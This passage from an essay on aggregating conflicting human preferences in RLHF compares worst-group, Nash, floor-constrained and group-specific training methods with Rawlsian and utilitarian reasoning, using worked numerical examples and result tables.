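The method fits each group's reward model to that group's labels alone. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and 1% come from the minority, the minority's reward model learns from only 100. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the guaranteed bound on that model's error is about ten times larger than it would be with all 10,000.

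*SharedRep-RLHF* keeps the worst-group objective but treats each group's reward as a mixture of features learned from everyone's labels. Only the proportions differ between groups. If both groups value correct answers, for example, the majority's labels help the minority's reward model recognise them.

The researchers tested this on film reviews and on school maths problems. In the maths task, the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score:

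| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | **0.69** | 0.24 | **0.31** |
| 5% | 0.63 | **0.69** | 0.14 | **0.29** |
| 10% | 0.65 | **0.71** | 0.19 | **0.29** |
| 15% | – | – | **0.32** | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | **0.72** | **0.30** | 0.27 |

A worst-group model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, so both methods fell well short of what was possible. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, it did slightly worse than training separate models once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough labels and the shared features only restricted its reward model. The score for separate models fell from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary a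 lot between training runs.

This problem does not arise in Rawls's theory, because his parties know in advance which primary goods everyone needs. They can give priority to a small group without first estimating its preferences from a few hundred clicks.

Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. *SharedRep-RLHF* derives a number of comparisons that is enough to do so. This number grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the number by 16.

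### A compromise, or taking turns

Zhong and colleagues let the developer choose among the three objectives. In their example, outputs A and C each give everything to one group, while B is a compromise that gives both groups ½. The sum objective scores all three outputs equally, but the Nash and worst-group objectives score B highest.

But B scores higher than the alternatives under both objectives only if the model must always give the same output. If the model gives A on half of prompts and C on the other half, each group also averages ½, so this mix scores the same as always giving B under both objectives.

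Whether it is as good depends on how people use the model. Someone who sends a thousand prompts gets their preferred output about half the time, but someone who asks a single important question either gets it or does not.

A developer who wants B can apply the caution to each answer before averaging. *TriAlign* (2026) does this with a Nash-inspired term. It adds a bonus of λ × log(R + ε) to each group's reward R, then averages over outputs. Here λ sets the strength of the bonus and ε is a small positive constant. An output that gives one group nothing gets a very low bonus for that group, so B scores higher than alternating between A and C.

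The bonus also makes the objective a blend of the sum and the product. If policies P, Q and R from the earlier table always gave each group the same score and ε were negligible, the formula would select P for λ below about 1.35 and Q for λ above it. It would never select R, however large λ was, because Q has both a higher sum and a higher product.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that fairness requires averaging first. Its formula weights scores by rank, as Buchak's does, and can move from the sum to the minimum as the weights change. The disagreement is about whether a bad answer today is acceptable if a good one tomorrow makes up for it.

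Zhong and colleagues estimate each party's rewards from limited data, so they judge every policy by the least favourable rewards that the data still allow. This caution is unrelated to fairness, and they apply it under all three objectives. They find that the loss from estimation error shrinks at the same rate under each, so their result gives a developer no statistical reason to prefer one. *SharedRep-RLHF* does find a disadvantage for the worst-group objective, because its guarantee also requires identifying the right group.

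Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties, grouped into three clusters with different preferences. Each of three prompts had nine possible answers, which makes 729 policies. Their method came closer to the best possible product than pooling did at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. More data didn't close the gap for the pooled models, even when every party had equal weight.

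The policy trained to maximize the product also beat the pooled policy on the sum and the minimum. As with the Tulu2-7B result, this is good evidence against pooling but hardly any evidence for one objective over another.

They defend the Nash objective on the grounds that it never selects a policy when another is better for some party and worse for none, and that it gives more weight to gains for parties with low scores. They don't claim that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose it, and they leave it to someone outside the method to choose the parties, set their weights and decide which preferences to admit.

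### Maximising the sum while limiting harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the sum, citing Harsanyi's theorem, and add a minimum for each person. They measure how well a model serves a person by averaging, over the choices it has to make,

strength of the person's preference × (probability that the model picks the answer they prefer − ½).

A model that tosses a coin every time scores 0 for everyone, and a negative score means the person would be better off with the coin.

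The developer then maximises the weighted sum of these scores, subject to a floor for each person or group. A floor of 0 means that nobody does worse than with the coin. The developer could instead let each person lose at most a small fraction of their best possible score. The strictest common floor is the highest level that everyone can reach at once, which protects the worst-off person as far as possible. If several models meet this floor, the developer chooses the one with the highest weighted sum, whereas under leximin the choice would depend on the second worst-off person's score.

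Among P, Q and R, the sum objective with no floor selects P, which gives the groups 10 and 1. If each group must get at least 2, the best policy behaves like P half the time and like Q the other half. The groups then get 8.5 and 2 on average, a total of 10.5, compared with 10 for Q alone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor acts like extra weight for the people it protects. Here, the floor raises group 2's weight from 1 to 1.5. P and Q then tie at 11.5, so the blend is among the best options. But P alone is equally good by these weights, and it leaves group 2 with only 1. The new weights therefore don't guarantee the floor, and the developer has to enforce it directly.

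They tried the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Under both the unrestricted sum and pooled RLHF, some people did worse than with a coin toss. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of this drop.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose 999 people prefer one answer to every question and one person prefers the other, all by the same small amount. With a floor of 0, the model must toss a coin every time, so one person's objection removes the whole benefit for everyone else. If that person may lose up to 5% of their best possible score, the model can still follow the majority only 52.5% of the time.

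A floor of 0 guarantees only that the model is no worse than a coin toss, which may be far from enough for a patient who needs correct advice. It can also give great power to someone who has an unusual taste but no particular need. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose a quite different kind of minimum. They set an income that they thought people could live on, and considered what it would cost everyone else. Rawls's restricted utility also ties the minimum to people's needs.

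A floor of 0 has one practical advantage, which is that the developer can check that a person's score isn't negative without comparing that person's preferences with anyone else's. A floor set at a fraction of each person's own best score has the same advantage. A single floor above or below 0 for everybody would require scores in comparable units, and so does the sum that the developer maximises once the floors are in place.

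Their comparison across all four domains covers another method, which lets a randomly chosen person decide each question. Total welfare under this method fell short of the highest achievable sum by 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. The shortfall was larger where majorities were narrower. The food-donation figure comes from only 19 people.

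These losses matter because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF can have the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes that the model picks between two answers with the probabilities that best fit the pooled labels. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model would pick the higher-reward answer much more often than this.

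### Who counts as worst off in practice

The methods differ in whose scores they combine as well as in how they combine them:

| Work | What it maximises | Whose scores | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Lowest score | Clusters of similar raters | Egalitarian rule, citing Sen |
| *SharedRep-RLHF* | Lowest score | Groups known in advance | The same rule |
| Zhong and colleagues | Sum, product or lowest score | Known parties, each a person or a group | Efficiency and balance |
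| *TriAlign* | Sum plus a logarithmic bonus | Social groups | Avoiding bias towards majority or high-performing groups |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Weighted sum with floors | Individuals or groups | Harsanyi's theorem, for the sum |
| *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* | Scores weighted by rank | One agent's objectives | Theories of distributive justice, including Rawls's |

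The egalitarian rule that Chakraborty and colleagues cite applies to individuals, but their method compares group averages. Suppose everyone in one group scores 4, while in another group of ten, nine people score 6 and one scores 0. The averages are 4 and 5.4, so the worst-group objective helps the first group, although the worst-off person is in the second.

Averaging over questions can hide bad results too. *APPA* (2026), a method for training on data from several groups, averages each group's score over all test questions and reports the lowest average. A group could score well and still get poor answers to the few questions that matter most to its members.

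The last row of the table is even further from Rawls, because an agent's objectives aren't people. A robot might have to balance speed against energy use, but neither objective has life prospects or can object to an unfair agreement. Rawls's argument therefore doesn't apply, though there may be good engineering reasons not to neglect any objective.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests how existing models behave in simple games and compares the players' results with each other. It scores outcomes in three ways: by the sum of the two players' payoffs, for which it cites Harsanyi; by the lower payoff, for which it cites Rawls; and by the product, for which it cites Nash. Rawls's principle, however, concerns shares of primary goods, not payoffs in a game. The choice of measure matters in the game of Chicken, where each player can give way or refuse. If both get 3 when both give way, and they get 1 and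 5 when only one does, the sum is 6 either way, but the lower payoff and the product are both higher when both give way. The three measures agree in most of the benchmark's games, so its main results use only the sum.

Rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because their size depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose group 1's raters are consistent, and their reward model gives good answers 1 and bad answers −1. Group 2's raters are rushed and less consistent, so their model gives 0.25 and −0.25. If both groups always get the answers they prefer, group 2 looks much worse off, with a score of 0.25 against group 1's 1. If both always get the answers they dislike, group 1 looks worse off. A developer who trains a reasonably good model may therefore give priority to the group whose raters were least consistent.

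A result in *SharedRep-RLHF* points to the same conclusion. It identifies the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over possible outputs, and inconsistent labels tend to produce such a policy. The result can't hold for rewards in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy. The paper fixes these constants by using a particular form of reward, and this choice has the same weakness as the earlier choice between measuring an answer's length from 0 or from 400 words.

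Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses AI-generated labels for the rest. They count a person as disadvantaged if the resulting labels represent that person's preferences inaccurately. Their method spends the budget for human labels where the expected benefit is greatest, with extra weight for disadvantaged people and for any group the developer selects.

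With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy that a model loses when it trains only on AI labels. Most of the participants were synthetic personas, but the method addresses a real reason that models serve small groups poorly, which is that nobody has asked those groups enough questions.

Its measure of disadvantage can still be misleading. Ding and colleagues measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. If Ann is equally likely to choose either of two answers, the AI's best possible prediction is 50%, which has an expected error of 0.25. If Bob would choose one answer 95% of the time and the AI predicts 70%, the expected error is only 0.11. Ann counts as more disadvantaged and gets the human label first, even though the AI's prediction for her could not be better and she may hardly care which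 answer wins.

### Different outputs for different groups

A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different people different outputs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes account of the groups a user belongs to. If half of users assign output A a utility of 1 and output B a utility of 0, and the other half assign the reverse, any single mixture of the two outputs yields an average utility of ½. A policy that distinguishes the two kinds of user can give everyone a utility of 1.

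The groups may overlap, so a user could belong to one by language and another by profession. The method aims to ensure that no group's members would, on average, clearly prefer some fixed mixture of outputs to what they get. Brodkey and colleagues then compare each group's average utility with the highest average it could have had from any fixed mixture.

They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The best fixed mixture would have given the worst-served group 1.08 times the utility that the method achieved. The ratio was 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same mixture.

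The guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently, because their choices then show less about how strongly they feel. If people pick the better output 73% of the time when the utility gap is as large as possible, the ratio can't exceed about 1.08 once there is enough data. If they pick it 99.3% of the time, the limit is about 2.5. The ratio approaches 1 if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is free to give it.

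This is an attractive solution for coffee, and probably for the length or tone of an answer. But it requires the developer to know which groups a user belongs to, and it can't help when a single decision applies to everybody, such as which patient gets a kidney. The method also still optimizes for the average within each group, so it may serve a person badly if their preferences differ from those of every group they belong to.

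### What the leading laboratories' methods imply

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, citing descriptions of their methods by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But RLHF is a family of training methods that doesn't specify how to combine conflicting preferences. A laboratory using it might pool every label, give some raters more weight, or keep groups separate and raise the lowest group's score. Wojtowicz and colleagues think the standard approach largely sidesteps how to reconcile people's preferences.

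A laboratory can settle that question before training begins by reducing raters' votes to a majority label. A 51% majority then produces the same label as a 99% majority. Halpern and colleagues include Anthropic's original work on Constitutional AI among the prominent examples of this practice.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a secular reply to a grieving user and 40% prefer a religious one. If the developer keeps all the labels and the model reproduces their proportions, it gives the religious reply 40% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the training data contain no record that anyone preferred the religious reply, and neither the sum nor the worst-group objective can take that 40% into account. A developer's aggregation rule therefore includes how it prepares its labels as well as the formula it maximises.
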